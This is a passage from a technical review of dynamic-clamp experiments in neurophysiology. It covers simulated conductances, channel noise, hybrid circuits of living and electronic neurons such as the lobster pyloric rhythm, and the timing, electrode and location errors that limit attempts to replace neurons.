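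(A + IR)/(RC) = A/(RC) + I/C

where I is the driving current, R and C are the cell's resistance and capacitance, and A is a constant, which is negative if the cell rests below threshold. Added conductance lowers R. This changes A/(RC), which shifts the curve, but it leaves the slope at 1/C. The driving current produces a smaller depolarisation, but the cell charges faster, and the two effects on the slope cancel.

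Chance and colleagues changed the fluctuations alone by making each synaptic event larger and the events rarer by the same factor. This left the average conductance unchanged, because it is proportional to event size times rate, but raised the variance of the current, which is proportional to the square of the size times the rate. The neuron fired more, especially when the driving current was weak, and its firing rate rose less steeply as the driving current increased.

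A noisy injected current could therefore have reduced the slope too, but it would also have made the cell fire more at weak drive. The experiment needed the added conductance to offset this by shifting the curve the other way, and the combination comes close to a pure change of gain. *Synaptic background noise controls the input/output characteristic* (2003) also separated these influences, and found that the mean inhibitory conductance controlled the neuron's input resistance.

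A neuron's gain can differ between a quiet slice and a busy circuit. A copy of the neuron that received its synaptic input as a current, with no effect on its resistance, could therefore match the original in the slice but respond too strongly or too weakly in the circuit.

### Random channel opening in stellate cells

Single ion channels open and close at random. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations ignore this and treat the open fraction as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable when a cell has very many channels. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the error. If a cell has N channels and each is open with probability p, the standard deviation of the current divided by its mean is

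√[(1 − p)/(Np)]

If 1 per cent of the channels are open on average, the current varies by about 1 per cent with a million channels and by about 10 per cent with 10,000.

Stellate cells in the entorhinal cortex, which passes signals to the hippocampus, have few enough channels for channel noise to matter. Their voltage oscillates slowly when it is just below the firing threshold. *Noise From Voltage-Gated Ion Channels May Influence Neuronal Dynamics* (White, Klink and colleagues, 1998) reports that a persistent sodium current and a slow outward current drive these oscillations, and that fewer than 10,000 persistent sodium channels are involved.

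Dorval and White (2005) used block and rescue to test whether the randomness mattered. They blocked the persistent sodium current with a drug and replaced it with a simulated one. The oscillations returned when the simulated channels opened and closed at random, but not when the computer supplied the smooth average current. Both versions had the same average behaviour, so an experimenter who checked only the average current would have missed this difference.

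The word "oscillation" may be misleading here. Dodson, Pastoll and Nolan showed that rhythmic-looking peaks in the frequency spectra of stellate cells can arise without a periodic oscillator, when a cell filters random noise. If so, the channels supply the noise and the rest of the cell favours certain frequencies. A smooth copy of the channels would still fail, because it gives the cell no noise to filter. But a copy might succeed without simulating individual channels if it included noise of the right size and timing, from any source.

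In either case, the copy has to reproduce how large the fluctuations are, how long they last and how they change with voltage, but not the particular channel openings, which differ from one trial to the next in the living cell too.

Leaving out a different kind of detail may be harmless within limits. Some potassium channels, called SK channels, open in response to calcium inside the cell, which a dynamic clamp does not measure. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *SK and Kv4 Channels Limit Spike Timing Perturbations in Pacemaking Dopamine Neurons*, designed a simplified SK conductance for mouse dopamine neurons. Each spike added 4 nS, which then decayed with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. This rule suits a neuron that fires regularly, since calcium enters with each spike, but it would be inaccurate whenever calcium rose without a spike.

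### Granule cells and retinal neurons in 2026

Two studies from 2026 added conductances without first blocking a natural current. They tested what an added conductance can make a neuron do.

Danielewicz, Girier and colleagues (2026), in *Complex excitability and “flipping” of granule cells*, recorded from 17 granule cells in slices of mouse hippocampus. These cells fire faster as their input grows, until they enter depolarisation block, in which the voltage stays too high for the sodium channels to recover from inactivation and the cell almost stops firing. Eight of the 17 cells never fired faster than 12 Hz.

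The experimenters added a simulated sodium conductance to every cell: 50 nS in ten cells, 100 nS in four, 10 nS in two and 200 nS in one. Eleven cells also received a slow potassium current known as KM, three received an A-type potassium current, and three received both. In the slow-firing group, the average maximum rate rose from 7.5 to 36 Hz and the spikes grew from 128 to 143 mV, but the cells still entered depolarisation block at about the same input. In the fast-firing group, only one of the nine cells clearly changed.

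The large increase in the slow-firing cells is weaker evidence than it looks, because Danielewicz and colleagues adjusted the conductances for each cell until they saw an effect. The doses also differed between cells. The slow-firing cell that they present as typical received 200 nS each of sodium and KM conductance, while the typical fast-firing cell received 10 nS of each. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference between the groups came from the cells rather than the doses.

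In a little under half the cells, the added conductances produced a surprising effect that Danielewicz and colleagues call "flipping". The cell entered depolarisation block, began firing again when the experimenters increased the input further, and then entered block a second time. Half of these cells flipped once and the others two to eight times.

Their computer model suggests that the details of the sodium channel caused the flipping. The model flipped when its sodium channels had four states, two of them closed, but not when they had only one closed state. The simulated sodium channels added to the living cells had the same four states, and the experimenters saw clear flipping only with the added conductances. The flipping may therefore have come from the equations they chose. They argue that natural sodium channels also have several states, so unmodified neurons might flip too, but they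 did not find one that clearly did.

Huang, Taylor and Protti (2026), in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs*, simulated synaptic conductances in 37 mouse ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. The computer updated the conductances 40,000 times a second. Some ganglion cells fire strongly when an object moves in one direction (the preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way (the null direction). Previous recordings from such cells in rabbits had shown that motion in the null direction produces weaker excitation and stronger, earlier inhibition than motion in the preferred direction.

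Huang and colleagues replaced the rabbit conductances with smooth curves that had a time constant of 125 milliseconds. For directions between the null and preferred directions, they interpolated the strengths and delayed the inhibition by a further 125 milliseconds for every 45 degrees towards the preferred direction. The cells then fired an average of about 16 spikes for the preferred direction and 0.1 for the null direction. Their overall selectivity was close to what earlier experimenters had measured in rabbit cells responding to real motion.

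Because the inputs were artificial, the experimenters could combine them in ways that never occur in an eye:

| Change to the simulated input | Result |
|---|---|
| Excitation always at its weaker, null-direction strength | Maximum response fell from about 16 spikes to 6.9 |
| No increase in inhibition during motion | Null-direction response rose from 0.1 spikes to 6.7 |
| Inhibition always at its stronger, null-direction strength | Almost no spikes in any direction |
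| Both strengths fixed, only the timing of inhibition varied | Moderate selectivity remained |

In the last case, the average selectivity index was 0.69, equivalent to about five and a half times as many spikes for the preferred direction as for the null direction. Differences in timing alone can therefore make a cell selective, and adding differences in strength makes it more selective.

Huang and colleagues recorded from ganglion cells that were not known to be direction-selective, and the pattern of conductances was enough to make these cells behave selectively. The selectivity came from the inputs, which already differed with direction, and the cells only turned those differences into spikes. The injected current entered at the cell body, bypassing the branches where real synapses lie. In earlier experiments on direction-selective cells, simulated conductances reproduced the preference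 for one direction but produced fewer spikes than real visual stimuli did.

### What follows from a successful rescue

In the *Aplysia* experiment, two computed potassium currents replaced the ones that drugs had blocked. The neuron's own sodium channels still started every spike, its pumps maintained the ion concentrations, and its membrane combined the real and artificial currents. The result therefore supports the claim that these two currents are sufficient for spike broadening when a living cell supplies everything else. It does not show that other equations would fail, or that these equations would reproduce effects nobody measured, such as the chemical effects of ions entering through real channels.

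Successfully replacing currents one at a time also does not show that a fully artificial neuron would work. Suppose that experimenters replaced each of a cell's ten currents in turn, and every replacement worked. In each test, the nine real currents could have compensated for small errors in the tenth. With all ten replaced, the errors might cancel or accumulate. In the leech model, 0.3 nS could determine whether a neuron burst, which shows how little error some cells would tolerate.

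## Circuits of living and artificial neurons, 1995–2010

A simulated neuron, unlike a single simulated current, has to produce its whole voltage itself and respond to the neurons around it. Physiologists can test a simulated neuron by connecting it to living neurons in a hybrid circuit and checking whether the circuit behaves normally.

### Wiring a hybrid circuit

To let a living neuron and a model neuron affect each other chemically, an experimenter needs two artificial synapses, one in each direction. Both can use the same formula with the voltages exchanged. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give a formula for lobster synapses, which release more transmitter as the sending cell's voltage rises, even between spikes. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the current into the receiving cell is

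I = gS(E − V_post)

where V_post is the receiving cell's voltage and S is the fraction of the maximum conductance, g, that is switched on. S depends on the sending cell's voltage, V_pre. Below a threshold of −50 mV it falls towards zero, and above the threshold it moves towards

S∞ = tanh[(V_pre + 50)/10]

with voltages in millivolts. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1.

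For an inhibitory synapse with E at −80 mV and g at 100 nS, S moves towards 0.76 when the sending cell rises to −40 mV. If the receiving cell is at −55 mV, the current settles at 100 nS × 0.76 × (−25 mV), or about −1.9 nA. When the sending cell drops below −50 mV again, S decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and the inhibition fades.

In each cycle, the computer reads the living cell's voltage and calculates the current through each synapse. For the synapse onto the model neuron, V_pre is the living cell's voltage and V_post is the model neuron's. For the synapse onto the living cell, the two voltages swap roles. The computer injects the living cell's synaptic current through the electrode, adds the other current to the model neuron's membrane equation, and advances that equation by one step. The program already holds the model neuron's voltage, but if the artificial neuron is a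 physical circuit, the equipment also has to read its voltage and feed current into it.

The two synapses form a loop in which a spike in the living cell changes the model neuron's voltage, which then changes the current the living cell receives. With only the synapse onto the living cell, the living cell's activity would not affect the model neuron's firing.

It is not always clear whether signals in an early experiment passed both ways between the living neuron and the electronics. In *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system* (1991), a circuit of four electronic oscillators and a living neuron from the olive, a structure in the brainstem, kept oscillating after a single trigger. The abstract describes the connection as reciprocal, but Pinto and colleagues write that there was no feedback from the living neuron. If they are right, the experiment showed how a living neuron responds to a rhythm,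 but not that it helped produce one.

In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992), Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues used a digital signal processor to run model neurons in real time and connect them to a living network through simulated conductances. They pointed out that this adds completely known elements to a network that is otherwise only partly understood.

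### Two neurons that fire in alternation

Two neurons that inhibit each other can form a half-centre oscillator, in which they take turns firing. While one fires, it keeps the other silent. The turn ends either when the active neuron's firing weakens and releases its partner, or when the silent neuron recovers enough to escape the inhibition.

*Extended dynamic clamp* (Pinto, 2001) describes a program that could connect up to four neurons through as many as 18 artificial synapses, updating the currents at least 5,000 times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. The experimenter could change a synapse while the circuit was running. In one experiment, Pinto's group isolated a lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and a pyloric dilator (PD) neuron from a lobster's stomatogastric ganglion and joined them with artificial inhibition in both directions. When the experimenters switched on the clamp, the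 two cells began to burst in alternation.

The LP and PD neurons naturally inhibit each other, unlike the crab neurons that Sharp and colleagues joined in 1993, so the experiment replaced a pair of real synapses with simulated ones. Prinz and colleagues call the result "reminiscent" of what the cells do in the intact circuit, a fair description of the resemblance between the voltage traces. Both neurons were alive, so the experiment did not test whether an artificial cell could replace either.

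### A thalamic circuit with one living cell

The thalamus relays signals from the eyes and most other senses to the cortex. Its relay cells, called thalamocortical neurons, receive excitation from the retina and excite neighbouring reticular neurons, which inhibit them in return. During sleep, the thalamus produces brief trains of rhythmic activity called spindles. The relay cells' spikes then depend little on the spikes arriving from the retina, so the cortex is largely cut off from the eyes.

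Le Masson and colleagues (2002), in *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, rebuilt this arrangement with one cell of each kind. Prinz and colleagues describe the wiring:

| Neuron | What it was | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal ganglion cell | Analogue electronic circuit | None from the other two | Excited the thalamocortical neuron |
| Thalamocortical neuron | Living cell | Excitation from the retinal cell, inhibition from the reticular cell | Excited the reticular neuron |
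| Reticular neuron | Model running on a digital computer | Excitation from the thalamocortical neuron | Inhibited the thalamocortical neuron |

The living cell and the reticular neuron sent signals to each other, but the retinal cell sent signals without receiving any. This matches the anatomy, since the thalamus does not control the retina's firing.

The hybrid circuit produced spindle activity like that of the sleeping thalamus without an outside rhythm driving it. Spindles are usually explained by a calcium current in the relay cell that inactivates at ordinary voltages. Inhibition makes the cell's voltage more negative, which lets the calcium channels recover. When the inhibition fades, the channels open and the cell fires a rebound burst. The burst excites the reticular neuron, which inhibits the relay cell again. In the hybrid circuit, the living neuron supplied the calcium current,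 and the model neuron supplied the delayed inhibition that let the channels recover.

Le Masson and colleagues then changed only the strength of the artificial inhibitory synapse and found that it controlled how closely the relay cell's spikes followed those of the retinal cell. This makes sense if an incoming retinal spike can set when the relay cell fires under weak inhibition, while under strong inhibition the end of each inhibitory period sets the timing and much of the retinal timing is lost. The experiment needed an artificial synapse because a drug that weakened inhibition in a slice of thalamus would have affected every inhibitory synapse it reached.

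The experiment is good evidence that a single feedback loop can produce spindles and regulate the transfer of spikes. It is weaker evidence about replacing neurons, because Le Masson and colleagues did not remove a particular reticular neuron and compare the model with it. In a real thalamus, many reticular neurons inhibit many relay cells, and the experiment used one model neuron in place of this network.

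### The Hindmarsh–Rose neuron

The experiments closest to actual neuron replacement used the lobster's pyloric circuit, 14 neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion that control the pumping of food out of the stomach. Crabs have a similar circuit. According to *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons drive the rhythm. They rhythmically inhibit the lateral pyloric (LP) and pyloric (PY) neurons, which therefore fire at other points in the cycle.

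When physiologists isolate one of these neurons from the circuit, it often bursts irregularly. *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons* (Abarbanel, 2000) describes the individual cells as chaotic oscillators that together produce a regular rhythm. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until its behaviour becomes unpredictable. Abarbanel's group at the University of California, San Diego, found that three to five variables were enough to account for an isolated cell's voltage, far fewer than in a detailed model of its channels.

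This led them to equations that Hindmarsh and Rose had published in 1984. With the constants that Pinto and colleagues used, the three-variable version is

dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − 0.99z + I

dy/dt = 1.01 − 5.01x² − y

dz/dt = 0.00215[3.966(x + 1.605) − z]

Here x represents the membrane potential in arbitrary units, y a fast current, z a slow current, and I a constant input. The equations omit sodium and potassium conductances and reversal potentials, but their terms have similar effects. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the expression 3x² − x³ grows as x grows, so a rise in voltage speeds itself up, as it does in a real cell when sodium channels open. A large x also drives y down, which ends the spike.

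The third equation turns single spikes into bursts. While the neuron is firing, x is high on average and z slowly climbs. The first equation subtracts z, so the firing eventually stops. Then z falls until a new burst can begin. Because z adjusts about 465 times more slowly than y, each burst can contain many spikes. A later version added an even slower fourth variable to represent the movement of calcium between stores inside the cell and the surrounding fluid, and it was chaotic over a much wider range of settings.

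Chaos limits how closely any copy of such a cell can match the original. In the three-variable model, a small difference between two otherwise identical neurons grows about 2.7-fold every 100 units of model time. Even a perfect copy of an isolated lobster neuron would therefore soon fire at different times from the original unless it started in exactly the same state. A fair comparison has to rest on the pattern of bursts and how it responds to input, rather than on matching individual spikes.

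The San Diego group built the equations as an analogue circuit from standard amplifiers and multipliers, using components accurate to about 5 per cent. The circuit solved the equations without a computer, and the group could connect it to a living cell without converting signals between analogue and digital form. They also added an amplifier that could stretch or shrink different parts of the output waveform, and used it to match the height of the spikes and the depth of the pauses between bursts to each living neuron they worked with. Because the experimenters adjusted the waveform to match, its agreement with the living neurons is not evidence for the equations.

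### An electronic neuron in the lobster's stomach circuit

In October 1999 the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) announced that the group had disturbed the pyloric circuit's rhythm by removing crucial living neurons. When the group then connected the electronic neuron, built from $7.50 worth of parts, the network returned to its normal state. Abarbanel said they had "created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it."

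Szucs, Varona and colleagues published the work a few months later in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000). *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, written by five of the same six authors, describes the experiment more narrowly. A three-variable electronic neuron replaced the AB neuron and interacted with an isolated pair of PD neurons. By that description, the electronic neuron worked with two other cells, rather than the 13 that the announcement might suggest. But the AB neuron is part of the pacemaker group, so it was an important cell to replace.

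UCSD judged recovery by the return of the normal oscillations and gave no figure for how closely the new rhythm matched the old one. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (2000) reports that electronic neurons could "rescue patterns" lost when the experimenters removed key cells. Like the rescue of a single current, the rescue of a pattern shows that the replacement supplied something the remaining cells needed. The AB neuron may also have supplied things this test did not measure.

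The electronic neuron left out most of the AB neuron it replaced. The AB neuron's electrical connection to the PD neurons is easy to imitate. But the AB neuron also belongs to the group that inhibits the LP and PY neurons chemically, and the electronic neuron released no transmitter. It had no receptors, so a substance such as proctolin would have had no direct effect on it. It did not reproduce the cell's individual conductances, branches or internal chemistry.

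UCSD called this the first time that artificial and living neurons had worked together in a network, but Pinto and colleagues credit Le Masson's group with earlier replacements. By 1995 that group had run a model neuron with three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel on a digital processor. The model replaced an LP, a PD or a PY neuron at various times, and many features of the pyloric rhythm survived. Laflaquiere, Le Masson and colleagues later connected a detailed analogue neuron to living cells from the same ganglion, which they described in *Analog circuits emulating biological neurons in real-time experiments* (1997).

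The San Diego work was new in how little the replacement neuron contained. A model with eight kinds of channel and a circuit with no channels both sustained a recognisable rhythm. This supports the idea that a neuron's role in a small circuit does not depend on its internal details. It also means that researchers could not use the rhythm to tell a fairly detailed copy from a very crude one.

### Testing the electronic neuron with different connections

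Changing the strength and direction of a connection is a more demanding test, because the artificial neuron has to respond correctly to several inputs. Elson, Selverston and colleagues (1998), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Biological Neurons*, had already studied two living neurons with a natural electrical connection. An artificial coupling of about −200 nS cancelled that connection. The cells' slow oscillations were synchronized when the net coupling was positive and alternated when it was negative.

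Pinto and colleagues repeated the experiment with two four-variable electronic neurons. To measure how well the bursts coincided, they filtered out the spikes and calculated how far the two remaining slow waves differed. The same sharp change appeared as the coupling went from positive to negative. The electronic pair also showed finer changes as the positive coupling grew stronger. The bursts first synchronised irregularly and then became regular. The spikes then synchronised too, and finally the whole pattern became irregular again while the two neurons stayed synchronised. There were too few measurements from the living pair to check for these finer changes.

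Pinto and colleagues then connected an electronic neuron to a living PD neuron that still had its natural partners. They used the drug picrotoxin to block chemical inputs from the rest of the circuit. Without the artificial connection, the electronic and living neurons burst independently. Negative coupling made their bursts alternate, and positive coupling made their bursts coincide, though not their spikes. Because the experimenters added the electronic neuron without removing a living one, the result shows that it could join the pacemaker group, but not that it could replace a member.

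Two electronic neurons coupled by mutual chemical inhibition burst regularly at a conductance of 20 nS, irregularly between 25 and 50 nS, regularly again up to 150 nS, and irregularly beyond that. Elson had tested a living LP and PD pair at four strengths between about 20 and 60 nS and had seen only regular alternation. The living cells may lack the irregular range, but the two conductance scales were not directly comparable, and the LP and PD neurons are different cell types, whereas the electronic neurons were nearly identical. Pinto and colleagues presented the electronic results as predictions for future experiments.

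### Replacing the output of a leech sensory cell

The lobster experiments mostly compared bursts, whereas Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003), in *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, tested whether an electronic neuron could produce the right number of spikes in another cell at the right times. They used the connection from a P cell, which responds to pressure on the leech's skin, to an AP neuron. In each of ten experiments, they stimulated the P cell with a train of brief pulses and recorded the AP neuron's response. They then gave the same kind of stimulation to an electronic neuron whose artificial synapse fed current into the AP neuron.

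The electronic neuron had only two variables. Its synapse had a third, n, which represented the concentration of transmitter:

dn/dt = Θ(V_pre − V_thr) − γn

The function Θ is positive only when the sending cell is above a threshold voltage, so n rises during each spike and then decays at the rate γ. At low values of γ, some transmitter from one spike remains when the next arrives, and the effects add up. The injected current was an S-shaped function of n and also depended on the AP neuron's voltage.

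Aliaga and colleagues varied γ and the strength of the synapse until the AP neuron's response to the electronic neuron matched its response to the P cell. At a γ of 55 per second, a decay time of about 18 milliseconds, the two recordings had the same number of spikes with the same timing. Because they tuned the synapse to produce this match, the result shows that the simplified equations can describe the connection, but not that they predict its behaviour. Better evidence is that when they changed the AP neuron's depolarisation, its responses to the living and electronic neurons changed in similar ways.

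The P cell stayed in the ganglion throughout, and the device replaced only its effect on one other neuron. The loop was also only partly closed, because the AP neuron's voltage affected the current through the artificial synapse but not the electronic neuron itself. Replacing the P cell completely would have meant connecting the device to the skin and to every other neuron the P cell contacts.

### What a normal rhythm can hide

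In *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons*, simple, regular pulses of negative current were enough to make a chaotic LP neuron fire regularly. A pulse generator would therefore pass a test based only on whether the LP neuron became regular, even though the generator does not respond to the neuron's activity.

Lane, Samarth and colleagues, in *Synergistic plasticity of intrinsic conductance and electrical coupling restores synchrony*, report that motor neurons in the crustacean heart circuit produce almost identical, synchronised output even though their conductances differ. An engineer copying one of these cells could therefore use more than one set of conductances, which makes replacement easier.

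*Frequency regulation demonstrated by coupling a model and a biological neuron* (2001) describes a hybrid circuit in which a living pacemaker neuron and a model neuron inhibited each other through synapses that weakened with repeated use. Over a wide range of conditions, the circuit could settle into either of two stable rhythms without any change in its settings. The living neuron's own properties controlled one rhythm, and the strength of the synapses controlled the other. An experimenter who always started the circuit in the same state might see only one rhythm, and could wrongly conclude that a replacement neuron behaved normally.

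*A network of electronic neural oscillators* (2005) compared three connected electronic Hindmarsh–Rose neurons with the lobster's pacemaker group, which also has three neurons. When the experimenters injected an alternating current into one neuron, the electronic network responded to this outside rhythm as the living group did. Matching the response to a disturbance is a better test of functional equivalence than matching undisturbed bursting. But the electronic network was separate from the living one. UCSD's announcement had described a more ambitious next step, replacing the lobster's neurons one by one until the whole circuit was electronic. Philosophers have imagined doing the same to a brain.

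Such a replacement might also seem to work differently after several hours. Prinz and Marder connected a model neuron to the living pyloric circuit through artificial inhibitory synapses in both directions. With suitable synapses, the extra neuron slowed the rhythm. Over the following hours the living neurons raised their frequency, and this change reversed after the experimenters disconnected the model. Living cells can therefore adjust to an artificial neuron, so a slightly faulty replacement could appear to improve because the cells around it had changed.

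## Errors of timing, electrode and location

A circuit can recover its rhythm even when the injected current is fairly inaccurate, but a close copy of a neuron needs a current closer to what real channels would pass. The current from a dynamic clamp differs from this because the computer always works from a slightly old voltage, the electrode that delivers the current distorts the voltage reading, and all the current enters the cell at one place. Since about 2001, physiologists have greatly reduced the timing and electrode errors, but they have made less progress with location.

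### When a held current becomes unstable

Suppose the computer adds a constant conductance g, with reversal potential E, to a cell of capacitance C. It reads the voltage, injects −g(V − E), and holds that current for a step of length dt. If we ignore the cell's own leak, the membrane equation gives a voltage change of −(g·dt/C)(V − E) during the step. The deviation from E at the end of the step is therefore

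(V − E)_new = (1 − g·dt/C)(V − E)_old

The same factor multiplies the deviation at every later step. Real channels would pass less current as V approached E, so the deviation would shrink smoothly and never change sign. The clamp instead holds its current fixed until the next reading, so the current can carry V past E.

If g·dt/C is below 1, V approaches E from one side, slightly too fast. Between 1 and 2 the factor is negative, and V swings back and forth across E by smaller and smaller amounts. Above 2 the swings grow. At 2.5, for example, a deviation of 20 mV becomes −30 mV after one step and 45 mV after two.

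An extra step of delay makes this worse. If the current calculated from one reading reaches the cell only a step later, the deviation x follows

x(n+1) = x(n) − (g·dt/C) x(n−1)

Assuming that x is multiplied by a constant λ at every step gives λ² − λ + g·dt/C = 0. When g·dt/C exceeds ¼, the solutions for λ are complex numbers and the voltage oscillates. The size of λ is then the square root of g·dt/C, so the oscillation grows once g·dt/C exceeds 1, half the previous limit. For a cell of 100 picofarads, the limits are:

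| Step length | Updates per second | Divergence above | Divergence above, with one extra step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 100,000 | 20,000 nS | 10,000 nS |
| 50 microseconds | 20,000 | 4,000 nS | 2,000 nS |
| 500 microseconds | 2,000 | 400 nS | 200 nS |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 200 nS | 100 nS |

Some experiments use conductances of about this size. *A Reinterpretation of the Relationship Between Persistent and Resurgent Sodium Currents* describes adding a model sodium conductance of 400 nS to mouse neurons, though only some of the channels in such a model are open at any moment. The limits are also proportional to C, so small cells become unstable first.

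Preyer (2007), in *Coupling and Synchrony in Neuronal Networks*, observed this kind of instability while adding a slow potassium current to an *Aplysia* neuron. As Preyer raised the maximal conductance, the voltage began to ring at the end of each spike. The ringing also appeared with a different dynamic-clamp system, and when an electronic model cell with no ion channels replaced the neuron, so neither the neuron nor one faulty computer can explain it. Preyer notes that experimenters usually choose an update rate to suit the speed of the channel they are simulating. Even a slow channel can require a faster rate, because the stability limit depends on the size of the conductance.

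### Late and irregular updates during a spike

A stable clamp can still be inaccurate, especially when it simulates the sodium current that starts a spike. In *High-resolution intracellular recordings using a real-time computational model of the electrode*, Brette, Piwkowska and colleagues (2007) defined the start of a spike as the point where the voltage was rising at 83 mV per millisecond. At that rate, the voltage rises by about 4 mV in 50 microseconds and about 42 mV in 500. In the squid axon, 4 mV of extra depolarisation could raise the sodium conductance 2.7-fold. The conductance takes time to respond, which reduces the error, but a simulated sodium current will still lag when a real one would be reinforcing itself.

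According to Prinz and colleagues, dynamic clamps running under Windows in 2004 updated the current 2,000 to 20,000 times a second. They judged this fast enough for most purposes but thought it could reproduce fast sodium currents only crudely. Systems based on Real-Time Linux or dedicated processors updated the current 20,000 to 50,000 times a second.

A dynamic clamp that is fast enough on average still makes errors if some updates come late. Windows shares the processor between programs and can interrupt the clamp at any time. The last current then keeps flowing while the cell's voltage changes, and if the program uses a fixed time step, its simulated gates also fall behind. Prinz and Cudmore report that Pinto's 2001 program solved part of this problem by using a variable time step. This keeps the gates on schedule, but the cell still receives the wrong current during the delay.

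A "hard" real-time system guarantees that every update happens within a fixed margin. *Real-Time Control of Biological Experiments via dynamic clamp*, a summary from White's laboratory, puts that margin at a few microseconds for the laboratory's own system, while "soft" real-time systems are occasionally late by milliseconds. In the laboratory's simulations and experiments on living cells, even small timing errors substantially distorted the shape of spikes but affected the average firing rate much less. An experimenter who checks only the firing rate could therefore miss a faulty clamp. The distortion would be serious in a study of spike broadening, such as Ma and Koester's, but might not matter in a study of bursting.

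Later systems are faster and steadier. *High-speed dynamic-clamp interface* reports more than 100,000 updates a second, with little variation in timing, on a common type of personal computer. This is about as fast as the cheap system that Desai and colleagues built. Not every laboratory needs that speed, and Huang and colleagues used 40,000 updates a second in 2026.

Ayala, Lareo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time closed-loop protocol to assess neural variability in temporal coding*, measured the timing of RTXI, a free hard real-time program that White's group helped to develop. They used it to trigger stimuli in Hindmarsh–Rose neurons, not to simulate conductances. With a 100-microsecond cycle, cycles started about half a microsecond late on average, and the longest delay they list was 17 microseconds.

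### The electrode's effect on its own reading

Most mammalian neurons are too small to take two electrodes easily, so a single electrode has to both inject the current and record the voltage. The fine glass electrodes that Brette and colleagues used had resistances of 65 to 110 megaohms. A current of 1 nA through an 80-megaohm electrode produces a voltage drop of 80 mV, nearly the height of a spike, which the amplifier records together with the cell's own voltage.

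In an ordinary recording, the experimenter can sometimes correct the error caused by the electrode's resistance afterwards. In a dynamic clamp, the computer uses the false voltage reading to calculate the next current. If a resistance R remains uncorrected, a current I produces an error of RI in the reading, which changes the next current by −gRI, where g is the simulated conductance. The error grows from step to step if gR is greater than 1. With 10 megaohms uncorrected, this happens when g is above 100 nS, however fast the computer is, as long as the electrode settles within each step.

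This helps to explain why the benefit of faster updates depended on the electrode correction in Preyer's simulations. When the correction was nearly perfect, doubling the rate from 5,000 to 10,000 updates a second greatly raised the largest stable conductance. With a poorer correction, the benefit was inconsistent, and the faster clamp was sometimes less stable.

Physiologists had two older ways to correct for the electrode's own voltage. Bridge compensation subtracts a voltage proportional to the injected current, and the amplifier also compensates for the electrode's capacitance. This treats the electrode as one resistor and one capacitor, but real electrodes are more complicated, so brief errors remain whenever the current changes, and the dynamic clamp feeds them back into the cell. The other method, discontinuous current clamp, switches rapidly between injecting current and reading the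 voltage, so that the electrode's voltage can die away before each reading. In Brette and colleagues' experiments, this allowed only 1,500 to 3,000 readings a second, too few to follow a spike.

Brette and colleagues instead measured how each electrode behaved and had a computer subtract its effect, a method they called active electrode compensation. Once the electrode was inside the cell, they injected a random current for 5 to 20 seconds, changing it every 0.1 milliseconds. They then correlated the current with the recorded voltage to calculate a kernel, a list of numbers that describes how the reading responds over time to a brief pulse of current.

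This kernel combines the electrode's response with the cell's. The two can be separated because the electrode is much faster: its response typically decayed with a time constant of about 0.1 milliseconds and had vanished after 5. Brette and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the later part of the kernel, which came from the membrane alone, and used it to work out and remove the membrane's contribution to the earlier part. That left the electrode's kernel, K. During the experiment, the computer calculated the electrode's voltage from the recent history of the current,

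U(n) = K(0)I(n) + K(1)I(n−1) + K(2)I(n−2) + …

and subtracted U from each reading.

Suppose K has the values 50, 20 and 10 megaohms and then zero. When a current of 1 nA switches on, the electrode adds 50 mV to the first reading, 70 mV to the second and 80 mV from then on. The kernel gives the right correction at every step, whereas a circuit that subtracted 80 mV from the start would be wrong by 30 mV at the first reading and 10 mV at the second.

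Brette and colleagues tested the method on neurons in slices of guinea-pig and ferret cortex. They first added square pulses of conductance, for which they could calculate the correct response. The average error in the size of the response was 21 per cent with the new method and 67 per cent with discontinuous clamp, although the errors varied widely. With a fluctuating conductance that imitated synaptic background, both methods gave the average voltage to within about half a per cent. But only the new method reproduced the predicted mix of fast fluctuations, in four of five cells.

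The choice of method could reverse a biological finding. Earlier physiologists had shown that cortical neurons fire at a more negative threshold when the voltage rises towards it faster. Brette and colleagues found this relation in all seven of their recordings with active compensation. In the matching recordings with discontinuous clamp, the relation was absent in two and reversed in five. Discontinuous clamp took readings so far apart that the first one after a spike began fell at an arbitrary point on its upstroke.

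These tests did not compare the corrected voltage with an independent measurement from a second electrode. Samu, Marra and colleagues made that comparison in *Single electrode dynamic clamp with StdpC* (2012), using an electronic model cell and a pond snail's giant neurons, which are more than 100 micrometres across. They also adapted the method to Windows by adjusting the kernel to the irregular times at which the computer had updated the current.

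Active compensation assumes that the electrode's resistance is the same at every current, but only 9 of the 23 cases that Brette and colleagues examined showed no significant change, so experimenters have to select their electrodes. They also have to repeat the calibration if the electrode changes during a recording. Samu and colleagues advise that the membrane should respond at least ten times more slowly than the electrode, because otherwise the calculation cannot separate the two. The electrode still blurs the spikes slightly, because the correction covers the current that the computer injects but not the current that the cell drives into the electrode.

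### Channels that the electrode cannot reach

Even with perfect timing and a perfect electrode, the current enters the cell at one point, usually the cell body. Most synapses lie on the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input. Some of the current flowing along a dendrite escapes through the membrane, so a voltage change shrinks with distance. Fast changes shrink more than slow ones because more of their current goes into charging the membrane.

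This affects voltage clamp too. Spruston, Jaffe and colleagues (1993) found substantial errors in measurements of synapses on hippocampal neurons, even those fairly close to the cell body. A dynamic clamp at the cell body has the further problem that it calculates the current from the voltage there, whereas channels on a dendrite respond to the voltage around them.

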